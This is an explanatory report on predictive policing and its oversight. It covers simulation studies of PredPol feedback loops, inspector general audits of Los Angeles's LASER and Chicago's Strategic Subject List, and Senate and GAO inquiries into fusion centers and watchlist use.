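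MacDonald also argued that the software has no information about who lives where, and that an area gets more boxes because its residents report more crime. This is a serious argument, because if a poor neighborhood has more robberies, an accurate map will show more there, and its residents may want the patrols. The reporters did not compare the 38 agencies' predictions with later crimes, so they couldn't say whether the disparity in predictions was larger than the disparity in crime.

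But the company had claimed that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems. In 2018 its own founders calculated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have subjected Latino residents to two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents to 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They also devised a version that spread patrols more evenly but predicted crime less accurately. The company did not adopt it, MacDonald said, because it would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims.

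MacDonald's claim that the data came from victims was also only partly true. Experts and police told The Markup that the crime feeds included incidents officers had discovered themselves. Four agencies used the software to predict drug crimes, although the company advises against this because officers have much discretion over drug enforcement.

Eleven agencies released arrest records. In each agency's jurisdiction, the most-targeted places had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole, but arrests were no more common on days with a prediction than on days without one. The software apparently sent officers to places where they already made many arrests. Arrest records alone cannot show whether those places also had more crime.

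### Oakland: police records against a health survey

Drug use is one of the few offenses with a good measure that does not come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used it to test what PredPol's algorithm would do with skewed records. They worked in four steps:

1. They mapped drug crimes in the Oakland police records for 2010.
2. They estimated where drug users lived, by applying the answers from a national health survey to a synthetic population (a simulated set of residents that matches the census).
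3. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square of the city.
4. They ran it again, this time adding 20 percent to the crimes observed in each flagged square and feeding those extra crimes into the next day's forecast.

The first two steps produced very different maps. Drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two mostly poor and non-White areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm reproduced the pattern of arrests and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the survey showed similar drug use in both groups.

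The fourth step produced a feedback loop. The forecast crime rate in the flagged squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

PredPol objected that it does not use arrests or predict drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland records included incidents without an arrest. Lum wrote that the study examined drug crime because a measure independent of police records existed, and that the argument would apply to any records that miss more crime in some places than in others. Another objection was that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum answered that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use seems to happen indoors.

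These replies defend the general argument well, but drug possession is an extreme case. It usually has no victim to call the police, so the records depend heavily on where officers go. Burglary records may be much less skewed. The 20 percent increase is also an assumption, and patrols may discover far less additional crime than that. Akpinar and colleagues note that police made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols during the Pittsburgh trial.

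### A model with two districts

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out mathematically when a runaway feedback loop occurs. Their model has two districts, A and B, and one officer. An urn contains one ball for each crime on record, labeled with its district. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the district on its label. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball with the same label to the urn.

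Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. B then has 52.4 percent of the crime (11 out of 21) and would ideally get the same share of the visits.

Suppose the urn holds 40 balls for A and 60 for B. Over 1,000 days at that ratio, the officer would visit A 400 times and find 40 crimes, and visit B 600 times and find 66. B would supply 62 percent of the new records, more than its current 60 percent of the urn, so its share would rise and the officer would go there even more often. The same happens at 70 and 90 percent. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all of the visits. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the split settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on luck, and collecting more data never corrects it.

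The proof concerns the very long run: if each district starts with 50 balls, and ignoring random variation, it would take more than a trillion recorded crimes for B's share to reach 90 percent. The loop is much faster when the districts differ more and old records drop out, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with two Oakland districts that had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. The busier district should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved toward 100 percent.

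The outcome changes when residents report crimes themselves, because a call to the police adds a ball no matter where the officer is. This table shows the share of patrols the busier district eventually gets, assuming residents of both districts report crime at the same rate. The middle row comes from putting the numbers into the paper's formula.

| Records that the model uses | District B (11 percent against 10) | Busier Oakland district |
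|---|---|---|
| Only crimes that police discover | 100% | 100% |
| Both kinds, weighted equally | 53.6% | 59.9% |
| Only crimes that residents report | 52.4% | 56.7% |
| Correct share | 52.4% | 56.7% |

Reports from residents remove most, but not all, of the error in these examples. When Ensign and colleagues replaced the urn model with PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts fluctuated widely and still seemed prone to runaway feedback, even with many resident reports.

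They also proposed a fix that does not change the software. If police spend 90 percent of their time in A, the department discards 90 percent of the crimes that officers discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in B, then feeds the remaining data back into the software. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the correct shares. A department can do this only if its records show how police learned of each crime, and Plainfield's crime reports did not.

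### When some neighborhoods report less

The table's third row is correct only because residents of both districts report crime at the same rate. If people in A report 60 percent of crimes and people in B report 30 percent, a model that uses only those reports will send B about 35 percent of the patrols, although B has slightly more crime. Because no feedback loop is involved, the error stays the same size, and it lasts as long as the difference in reporting does.

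Akpinar and colleagues studied how unreported crime affects predictions, using a survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The researchers simulated crimes across the city's districts, deleted the share that residents would not have reported, and trained two models on the rest, one similar to PredPol's and the other a moving average. Both predicted too few hot spots in districts with low reporting, including some with a lot of crime. Victims in those districts would get less protection because their neighbors report fewer of the crimes that occur.

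It is harder to say which neighborhoods in the United States are harmed by uneven crime reporting. Federal surveys find that White victims of violent crime are less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims, according to The Markup. That difference would push predictions toward Black and Latino areas. Akpinar and colleagues review research that finds no consistent link between a neighborhood's poverty and its crime reporting. Police records alone are not enough to resolve the question. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) uses them to find places whose records differ unusually from those of similar places, but cautions that the difference is not an estimate of crime missing from the records.

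### Baltimore: prediction against hot-spot maps

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing in Baltimore, a comparison Lum and Isaac did not make for Oakland. The researchers rebuilt PredPol's algorithm from the published equations and tested it against two hot-spot maps, one drawn from the past month's crime and the other from at least a year's.

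Each method assigned simulated officers to neighborhoods for 300 days, starting in January 2019. The crimes came from the city's records. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime there, so two officers had a 75 percent chance. The next day's assignments drew on the detected crimes. The researchers tried eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and with or without crimes that residents reported. They ran each setting 20 times.

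All three methods showed feedback loops. PredPol detected the largest average share of crime over the 300 days in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighborhoods in five settings when measured by average police share, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. The year-long map usually had the largest racial gaps.

PredPol's advantage shrank over time. Patrols became more unequal across neighborhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month map, and in three under the year-long map. In most settings, the inequality grew fastest under PredPol. By the last day, the year-long map detected the most crime in six of the eight settings. The researchers suspect that a longer simulation, which they did not run, would also have changed the fairness ranking.

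The direction of the bias also depended on which crimes the data included. PredPol's simulated patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults. When the data covered all crimes, the patrols shifted toward White neighborhoods in most settings, although Black neighborhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

The model treats recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes that happened, and it uses the same 40 percent reporting rate in every neighborhood. Patrols in the model never deter anyone, so more officers always means more recorded crime. These assumptions affect the results, but they apply to all three methods, so the ranking of the methods is more believable than the size of any gap between them. The study gives good reason to doubt that a city can escape feedback loops by replacing prediction software with a hot-spot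 map.

### From a simulation to a real police department

A simulation can disprove a sweeping claim with a single realistic counterexample. The Oakland study did this by showing that an algorithm without racial data can still produce racially skewed patrols. Simulations can also help an overseer decide what to ask. The urn model, for example, gives an overseer reason to ask what share of records come from incidents that officers discovered themselves.

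Simulations cannot measure how strong the feedback loop is in a particular city, which depends partly on whether officers follow the predictions. In Plainfield, officers visited 129 of 23,760 predicted boxes, so the software could hardly have influenced the crime records. The Oakland and Baltimore studies used reconstructions of PredPol, which would not reveal a mistake in the version a department runs, such as the coding error that made a British model for predicting violence unusable.

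The loop's direction is uncertain too, because patrols can prevent crimes as well as discover them. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) measured this in a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol and asked not to be named. In November 2019 the police added burglary to the crimes PredPol predicted, which moved many of the boxes. PredPol kept generating the old set in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with similar ones they never saw.

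Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes when officers received the boxes. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence for this was weaker. For burglary or robbery, patrols may lower the count and lead the software to send fewer officers, which is the opposite of a runaway loop. For offenses that officers find by looking, the loop could run as it does in the Oakland simulation. Although serious crime fell, Jabri also found that the boxes widened the gap between Black and White people in arrests for serious violence and in traffic incidents.

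This is one jurisdiction, and outsiders could study few others in the same way. The Markup and Gizmodo filed more than 100 public-records requests with 43 agencies, and also asked for logs of officers' visits to the boxes. Nearly every agency refused to provide them. The Markup reports that many said they had stopped using PredPol and could no longer access the data.

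## Inspector general audits in Los Angeles and Chicago

Police departments can refuse to give reporters their logs, but an inspector general, working inside city government, can usually get the records and question the people who made them. Two inspector general reviews cover the best-known prediction programs in the United States. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined PredPol and LASER, a program that combined lists of people with hot spots. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined later versions of the list whose 2013 pilot RAND had studied.

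### How Los Angeles picked its "chronic offenders"

LASER stands for Los Angeles' Strategic Extraction and Restoration. Its designers compared it to laser surgery because police were meant to remove violent repeat offenders and leave the surrounding neighborhood undisturbed. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) started the program in 2011 in Newton, one of the department's 21 geographic areas, and had extended it to 16 areas by 2018.

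Each area was supposed to list 12 "chronic offenders". Analysts read arrest reports and field interview cards (officers' notes on people they have stopped), picked candidates and gave them points. The 12 people with the highest totals went on the list.

| Criterion | Original points | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any prior arrest with a handgun | 5 for each gun incident in the past two years |
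| Violent crime | 5 for any on the person's record | 5 for each arrest in the past two years |
| "Quality police contacts" in the past two years | 1 each | 1 each |

Suppose Adams is on probation, appears in police files as a gang member and has four qualifying contacts. Under the original formula, Adams scores 14 (5 + 5 + 4) despite never having been violent. Baker, who has a violent crime on record and a prior handgun arrest, scores 10 and ranks lower.

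The 2017 formula corrects this only if Baker's record is recent. Two violent arrests and one gun incident in the past two years would give Baker 15 points. If everything on Baker's record is older than that, Baker scores nothing and Adams may still have 14.

The department gave the auditors two documents on how to run the lists. Neither explained which crimes counted as violent, how to establish gang membership, what to do about arrests that never led to a conviction, or what a "quality" contact was. Staff said a "quality" contact meant a field interview about an incident involving a gun. One document suggested that officers might stop listed people when they saw them, and added that such stops should be legal "in many situations". The inspector general replied that every stop needs a legal basis.

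### The people on the lists

The auditors had a database of 637 people, 234 of them marked active. They also visited eight areas and checked 101 active cases in detail. Only 255 of the records broke the points down by category. Of those 255 people, 44 percent had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no gun-related arrest. Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* reported the 44 percent as a share of everyone on the list.

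Even for the 255, the 44 percent figure needs careful interpretation because the auditors estimated arrests by dividing each person's points by five. The 2017 formula ignored arrests more than two years old, and the original gave the same five points for one violent crime as for ten. A person with a long violent history could therefore appear to have one arrest or none. The figure shows that many listed people had earned few points for violence, a serious fault in a program meant for the most violent offenders, but it does not establish that 44 percent had little history of violence.

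Other findings do not depend on that calculation. The database held 112 people with no points, apparently because some areas chose people on the word of a detective or patrol officer. Three of the eight areas the auditors visited had listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes.

About 53 percent of active chronic offenders were Latino and 31 percent were Black, close to the shares among people the LAPD had arrested for serious violent crimes (49 and 34 percent). This comparison could reveal bias that the selection process added, but not bias in the arrests themselves.

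### One program, run differently in each area

The eight areas ran the program very differently. Five took informal referrals, and two ignored the points. Only four sent letters telling people that the police had singled them out for repeated arrests. Two areas did nothing further about the people they listed, while another told patrol officers to try to contact everyone on its list every day.

Officers were also supposed to receive a bulletin on each listed person, with a warning from the City Attorney's Office that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop. Only nine of the 16 areas that supplied bulletins to the auditors had used the approved format. One area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person, and later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". Three areas had produced bulletins before they were due to join LASER.

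No one at headquarters made sure the areas ran LASER the same way. The department had issued no formal order on the program, and departing coordinators sometimes trained their own replacements. Staff marked people as active or inactive with a checkbox that recorded no dates, so the auditors could not tell how long anyone had spent on a list. The inspector general accepted that some areas had good reasons to depart from the design. Some, for instance, had apparently stopped circulating bulletins because residents objected. But these differences meant that a person's chance of a daily visit depended on which station covered their street.

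The auditors found little recorded effect on most of the people listed. Officers looking for these people failed to find them about 70 percent of the time. The auditors could connect only one misconduct complaint and one use of force to the program.

These counts are weak evidence that the program did little harm. The auditors could not tell whether about half of the 2,250 entries in the database, including most of the arrests, were related to LASER. People who do not know they are listed cannot complain about it, and the auditors' methods did not include interviews with listed people. Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, objected in MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* that the audit had ignored the program's potential victims.

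### Why nobody could isolate the effect on crime

The other half of LASER was a set of 40 hot spots, where officers were supposed to spend time between calls. Location devices in police cars recorded 138,498 hours there in 2018. Just over half of those hours came from cars that were out of service. The department defended these hours, saying that even an empty police car deters crime. But three of the hot spots contained a police facility, and cars parked at those facilities may have accounted for up to a third of the total.

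Violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the LASER zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4 percent outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven areas and the same or worse in six. Without a comparison group, the auditors could not separate LASER's effect from other influences on crime.

The department had earlier evaluations of the pilot by Justice & Security Strategies, the research firm that helped design the program. The firm credited LASER with cutting Newton's homicides from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. It also reported that serious violent crime had fallen significantly in Newton but not in 18 other areas. But that comparison includes only one area with the program, and the police did not choose it at random. The firm also had a financial interest because it had received about $413,000 from the program's budget. The inspector general knew of no study of the later expansion.

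PredPol's records were worse. The LAPD was using the software to predict car thefts and thefts and burglaries from cars, and two systems measured how long officers spent in the predicted boxes. For the Devonshire area in 2018, one system recorded 3,877 hours and the other 901. For the Harbor area, the first recorded 9 hours and the second 373.

In the first system's citywide data, patrol time rose 41 percent and vehicle crime fell 3 percent, but the auditors had no reliable patrol figures to test whether the two were connected. In January 2019, 74 percent of the 24,247 recorded visits lasted less than a minute, so many of them were probably cars driving past. The audit therefore leaves open whether PredPol worked, but it does establish that after eight years the department had no sound way to find out.

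### Chicago scored almost everyone it arrested

The Chicago police's Strategic Subject List began with 426 names, and by July 2018 it had scores for 399,412 people. Each score estimated a person's chance of becoming the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, and federal grants paid $3.8 million toward them.

The model scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a nonviolent misdemeanor. Because police records had identification numbers only for people who had been arrested, the model left out anyone who had been shot but never arrested, even though it was supposed to predict such violence.

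In August 2016, Police Superintendent Eddie Johnson said that about 1,400 people drove Chicago's gun violence. Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago's Disastrous "Crime Prediction" Experiment* asks why, if so, the police scored hundreds of thousands. On an undated web page about the successor model, the department explained that the software has to calculate everyone's risk to find the small group at the top. That makes statistical sense, but the department did not limit the scores to that purpose. Every sworn officer could look them up, and from March 2015 officers also wrote them into arrest reports.

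Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. People whose first arrest came during those years had no score, while others kept one after four years without an arrest. The delay weakened the model because the scores left out recent events, which the department had said were the best predictors.

Many officers also misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander estimated that about 95 percent of people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were gang members. Police records confirmed gang membership for 16.3 percent. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3 of the model and described an input that version 5 no longer used. Two commanders did not know any formal training existed.

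Senior technical staff wrongly told the auditors that no outside agency had access to the scores. The police had agreed in July 2015 to share them with the Cook County sheriff, who used them in two anti-violence programs. Prosecutors sometimes received records that included the scores, and the police sometimes mentioned in emails to the mayor's office whether the people in a shooting had one. The advisory does not establish whether the staff knew the scores were being shared. The inspector general recommended an inventory of outside recipients, which would have let the staff answer correctly.

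### Outreach and enforcement used the same scores

Several commanders and a bureau chief told the auditors that the models existed only for Custom Notifications, a program in which police, social workers and residents visited people at high risk, warned them and offered help. On their web page, the police go further and say that "under no circumstance" does the successor model enter into enforcement decisions.

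The department's written orders for the earlier list show otherwise. The ACLU of Illinois (2025) has published one of them, General Order G10-01, among exhibits from a federal lawsuit. From January 2016 to February 2019, this order made the list part of the police strategy against gangs, and made being on it one of ten criteria for choosing people for a joint program with prosecutors. The program's aim, according to the inspector general, was "enhanced prosecution to detain, convict, and incarcerate" repeat offenders.

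The orders do not show how often commanders used the scores this way. Associated Press' *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police used the scores to pick people for targeted busts. John Hollywood, one of RAND's evaluators, thinks the public fear was largely unnecessary. His *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2024) describes a model that mostly predicted victims and that the police never managed to build into their operations. But the same presentation includes stopping people on the list "when noticed" among the ways officers used it.

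Under police rules, someone who had received a notification through this outreach could face harsher charging decisions after a later arrest. The scores also counted arrests that never led to a conviction. An arrest that ended in dropped charges could therefore raise a person's score, prompt a home visit, and lead to harsher treatment after the next arrest.

### An evaluation of version 1, a defense of version 5

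RAND's study of the pilot came out in August 2016. The Chicago Police Department responded on August 17 with *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). The department accepted that the pilot had not shown any benefit from the home visits, but called the findings outdated because RAND had studied version 1. It now used version 5, which it said was "more than 3 times as accurate".

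The department's objection had merit, because Version 5 relied mainly on a person's own recent arrests and injuries rather than on links to homicide victims. RAND had also tested what the police did with the list, not how well the model predicted. But a department could make the same objection to almost any evaluation, because a careful study takes years and software changes faster.

The statement also said that "repeated quantitative evaluations" had shown the model to be very accurate. The inspector general found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 through 5. The developers had tested their own work, and Hollywood's slides label the accuracy figures for the last version "self-reported". No one updated the version 5 scores after the month of the statement.

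### How the programs ended

| | Los Angeles | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Outside pressure | Critical report by campaigners, May 2018; public meeting, July 2018 | RAND's study, 2016; newspaper obtains a version of the list after a legal battle, 2017 |
| Suspension | Areas stop using the lists, August 2018 | None, though the scores go without updates for over two years |
| Audit starts | Police commission orders it, August 2018 | Under way by April 2019 |
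| Audit appears | March 2019 | January 2020 |
| Program closes | LASER, April 2019; PredPol, April 2020 | November 2019 |

In Los Angeles, public pressure led to the suspension of the lists before the auditors reported their findings. The public did not learn of the suspension for seven months. Garcia, who had campaigned against the program, learned of it from the audit.

At that point the department still intended to bring back the lists with narrower criteria and a right of appeal, and the inspector general welcomed the plan. Four weeks later the police commission, the civilian board that oversees the LAPD, held a hearing on the audit. Chief Michel Moore had already told the commissioners in a memo that officers would stop using chronic offender bulletins. At the hearing, Moore defended the wider data-driven approach. "We can't throw the baby out with the bath water," he said, according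 to Courthouse News. He argued that data-driven programs had helped bring the lowest crime rates in years and that their algorithms did not use race or gender.

One commissioner, Dale Bonner, asked why the department would not "push the pause button" on its location-based tools while it revised them. Moore replied that losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. The next day, the department ended LASER entirely. Its spokesman called the program "inconsistent," according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

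The audit's main criticism was inconsistency, so there is good evidence that it contributed to the decision to close the program. But the inspector general had recommended repairs, and objections from residents and commissioners probably explain why the program was closed instead.

The LAPD used PredPol for another year before dropping it. In a memo of April 15, 2020, quoted by BuzzFeed News, the police attributed the decision to the city's financial crisis and a freeze on new contracts. *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (The Next Web, 2020) reports that Moore cited projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to the audit, the LAPD was getting the software for free, so dropping it would save money only if the company was about to start charging. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited the group's campaign, which had gathered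 450 academics' signatures against PredPol the previous October. Both explanations may be partly right, since a tool with few defenders is easy to cut when money is short.

Chicago's advisory appeared almost three months after the program had closed, so its publication cannot have caused the closure. But the police knew that auditors were examining the models while they were deciding whether to close it. A department spokesman instead attributed the closure to a new RAND review. According to the Associated Press, RAND found that the model might identify people at higher risk of being shot, but that its scores went out of date too quickly to be much use to the police.

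The federal grant ended in September 2019, and the police had made no plan to continue without it. In August, the university still held the algorithm, and the police did not have a copy.

### What came next

Los Angeles replaced LASER and PredPol with "Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing" in April 2020. In its guidebook, the LAPD (2021) names neighborhood policing, location-based enforcement and a focus on victims as the main components of the new approach. Architecture of Surveillance's *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing (DICFP)*, a critical account, argues that the department renamed and reorganized much of LASER and still collects data on places and people.

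The guidebook partly meets the inspector general's request for written guidelines. It also requires an assessment of every project using the department's own data, but the inspector general had asked the department to look for independent evaluations. Closing LASER removed the immediate need for the recommended right of appeal, though that right is just as important if police still single people out under the new program.

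Chicago did not announce another list of people after the scoring ended. Its spokesman pointed to the Strategic Decision Support Centers, which were already running, where officers and analysts use surveillance video and gunshot detectors to direct patrols. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, which funds local policing projects, credits the LAPD with pioneering the idea. Police departments have adopted such centers faster than researchers have tested them. *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (2024), a study of the Chicago centers, notes that few evaluations exist.

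The inspector general also told the Chicago police to delete the old scores from their databases, cut off outside access and remove the list from their orders, since closing the program had not done any of this. In August 2019, the order on enhanced prosecution still referred to the list, seven months after the successor model replaced it. Scores that officers had written into arrest reports would be especially hard to remove because other agencies could also read those reports.

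Custom Notifications continued after the scoring stopped, using referrals from other sources. According to the inspector general, people who receive a visit may still face harsher charges if the police arrest them again.

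## Legislative and federal inquiries into fusion centers

No single auditor covers all of a fusion center's work, whereas the inspectors general in Los Angeles and Chicago each had one police department to examine. The most thorough outside examination of the national network came from Congress in 2012.

### The 2012 Senate investigation

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which can subpoena documents and witnesses, spent two years investigating federal support for fusion centers and published the results in October 2012 as *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*. Its staff surveyed centers across the country, reviewed grant records, interviewed officials and read intelligence from the centers.

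The DHS officers posted at fusion centers draft reports for the department to send to other federal agencies. The investigators collected the 610 drafts from April 2009 through April 2010, 188 of which DHS never published. Of the 386 unclassified reports it published, only 94 had any connection to terrorism. Most of the others dealt with drug smuggling, people smuggling or other crime. More than a quarter of the 94 duplicated information in a faster FBI reporting system, and some repeated information that was already public.

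The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat, but terrorist plots are rare, and a useful program could easily go 13 months without finding one. The stronger evidence against the program is that Congress had paid for counterterrorism work, yet only 94 of the unclassified published reports, about a quarter, were about terrorism.

Some of the unpublished drafts described lawful activity. One was about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, and others covered US citizens who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. Another draft described a motorcycle club's leaflet on how members should behave when police stop them, and a DHS reviewer pointed out that the advice was protected speech.

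DHS required only a week of training before it sent the officers to report on people in the United States. Those who repeatedly filed useless or possibly illegal reports faced no sanction.

DHS could not tell the investigators how much federal money had gone to the centers since 2003. Its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. The range is so wide because FEMA gives preparedness grants to the states, and each state decides how much to pass on to the centers. The grant program was worth more than $780 million in 2012 alone, according to *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark* (Dansky, 2012), a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union. DHS did not know what share of that went to fusion centers.

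The grant records showed some of what the centers had bought. The San Diego center spent nearly $75,000 on 55 flat-screen televisions. Officials there said they used the screens for "open-source monitoring", which they explained meant watching the news.

### The privacy review and its limits

Many of the worst drafts never left DHS because, starting in 2009, the department's lawyers and its privacy and civil liberties staff had to clear each report before publication. These reviewers objected to about 40 of the 188 unpublished drafts on civil liberties or privacy grounds. DHS rejected most of the others because they contained nothing useful.

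The review met the standard of finding a fault and changing practice. The investigators concluded that it had kept most of the troubling reports inside the department. But it also delayed the acceptable ones by months, which matters when a report warns of a threat. This was partly because reviewers had to work through hundreds of reports that officers should not have written.

DHS also kept the draft reports that its own staff had decided not to publish, including the names of the people in them. When a report naming someone on a mosque's list of speakers was cancelled, other agencies did not receive it, but a federal intelligence office still had it. The subcommittee thought that keeping the drafts might violate the Privacy Act, the 1974 law that limits the records federal agencies may keep on citizens and permanent residents.

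More fundamentally, the review was limited to reports filed with DHS. A center's state and local analysts could send bulletins to police departments without federal approval. Discussing the drafts DHS cancelled, Dansky notes that nobody knows how many similar reports the centers distributed in their own regions.

### Why Congress had missed the problems

Congress had held hearings on fusion centers for years. Much of that oversight dealt with whether DHS was giving the centers enough help, and lawmakers depended largely on DHS for evidence of what the centers achieved. The subcommittee found this evidence unreliable because DHS officials had overstated success stories and had told Congress that some centers existed when they did not.

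In 2010 DHS asked for an assessment of fusion centers' basic abilities, which found widespread weaknesses in how they shared counterterrorism information. The department did not give the assessment to Congress or discuss it in public. When the subcommittee asked for a copy, DHS first denied that the document existed, then disputed whether Congress could have it, and eventually handed it over.

The subcommittee got further than a committee relying on testimony would have because it had two years, the power to compel answers, and staff who compared the department's statements with its files. Testimony alone would have given it no reason to ask for a document it had never heard of. Few congressional committees can spend two years on one program.

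### The replies

DHS called the report outdated and inaccurate. The department also complained that the investigators focused on the information the centers produced and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials, according to Security Magazine.

The complaint about dates is partly justified, because the newest of the 610 drafts was more than two years old when the report came out. But the Brennan Center's figures for 2010 to 2017 suggest that later reports were not much more useful, although those figures cover a wider set of reports.

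The leaders of the full Senate homeland security committee also rejected the findings. They credited fusion centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". Dansky replied that the subcommittee had found no instance of a center preventing an attack. Both statements could be true, because a center may help the FBI with a case by looking up a license plate or an address after the FBI has identified the suspect. Such help is useful, but Congress funded the network to provide early warning.

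The investigators judged only what the centers contributed to federal counterterrorism, and accepted that the centers might be valuable for ordinary criminal investigations, public safety or disaster response. That limit answers part of DHS's complaint. The report is evidence that the federal government was paying for counterterrorism work and mostly getting something else, but it does not show that the centers are useless to the police who run them.

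### What became of the recommendations

The subcommittee wanted DHS to train its reporting officers better, track how much money each center received, tie that money to performance, and bring its practices into line with the Constitution.

Two years later, GAO found that DHS had begun to assess fusion centers' abilities and results but still could not accurately account for the federal funds the centers received. In 2022, the Brennan Center for Justice was still citing federal auditors' complaints that the grant system made it hard to tell how much money the centers received or how they used it.

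Tying funding to performance requires a way to measure performance, and the annual assessments, which are largely self-reported, only partly provide one. The Brennan Center argues that the centers' missions are now so broad that reliable measures are hard to design and overseers struggle to judge whether a particular activity was necessary. In a 2017 DHS survey, 94 percent of centers listed counterterrorism among their top five priorities, but only 16 percent of their analysts specialized in it. The two figures are compatible because generalists can also work on terrorism, but neither measures the value of a center's counterterrorism work.

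In 2013 GAO studied eight urban areas where fusion centers worked alongside FBI units and other intelligence offices, and counted 91 instances of overlap in analytical work such as writing intelligence reports. In 2017 the inspectors general of DHS, the Justice Department and the intelligence community jointly reviewed how counterterrorism information was shared. They found that unpredictable federal support had led fusion centers to concentrate on staying open instead of improving. This finding complicates the subcommittee's recommendation, because the possibility of losing money after a poor assessment would make a center's federal support even less predictable.

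In 2023, GAO returned to the DHS intelligence office, whose officers work in the fusion centers, to examine its privacy protections. The office was still reviewing its reports before release, the main change made in 2009. But it was not carrying out required audits of its information systems and bulk data, and had not decided who was responsible for those audits. Reviewing reports before release can stop a bad one, but it does not detect an officer who looks someone up and never writes a report.

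### Protest bulletins and the Brennan Center's proposals

The DHS review did not cover the bulletins that state and local analysts wrote for their own police. The Brennan Center for Justice based much of its case on these bulletins in its 2022 study. During the racial justice protests of 2020, the Minnesota center passed on an FBI report about a possible car bomb attack on the National Guard. It removed the FBI analyst's doubts about the source and presented the threat as definite. No attack took place. The Northern California center sent about 14,000 officers warnings about rallies without naming any specific threat. The Austin center in Texas wrote intelligence reports about a Juneteenth celebration and a meditation circle, and shared them with agencies including the Central Intelligence Agency and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

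The network also kept circulating false claims that "antifa arsonists" were starting wildfires in the western states, even though some people inside it tried to debunk them.

The study relies heavily on leaked documents and press reports. These are good evidence that particular bulletins existed, but not of how common such bulletins were, because journalists and campaigners had reason to pick the worst. An auditor could find out by checking a random sample of a center's bulletins against their sources. The subcommittee came close to this in 2012, but only for reports sent to DHS.

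Activists in Oregon allege in a lawsuit that the state's fusion center worked closely with a task force that included a sheriff's unit paid for entirely by Pembina, the company behind a gas pipeline they opposed. If so, a private company was funding police work on its own critics, and an audit limited to federal grants would not have found that funding.

No federal body accepts responsibility for fusion centers, so the Brennan Center asked the secretary of homeland security to require regular audits of them. It also asked Congress to create a special inspector general for the network, followed by a permanent oversight body. A special inspector general could trace a report from a local tip to a federal database, which neither a state auditor nor the DHS inspector general can easily do alone. California lawmakers considering the issue in 2026 still described a network without that kind of oversight.

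### What the FBI knows about local use of the watchlist

Federal agencies also lack information on how local police use the intelligence they receive. The terrorist watchlist is a good test because it is a single federal list managed by the FBI's Threat Screening Center, and police are supposed to call in when they encounter someone on it. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026) examined whether they do.

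An officer who stops a driver runs the driver's name through the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database used by police across the country. If the name may match someone on the watchlist, the officer receives an alert with instructions to call the screening center and not to tell the driver about the possible match. An FBI analyst then determines whether the driver is the person on the list. Fusion centers can also receive watchlist information through a DHS network. An agency generally needs reasonable suspicion to list someone as a known or suspected terrorist, so many people on the list have never been convicted of anything.

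Between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, 2,198 state, local and tribal agencies reported encounters that the FBI confirmed as matches. These encounters made up about 5 percent of all confirmed encounters. The number of unreported encounters is unknown. Calling to report a possible match is voluntary, and FBI officials told GAO that they would not want a call for every one because the call center could not handle the volume.

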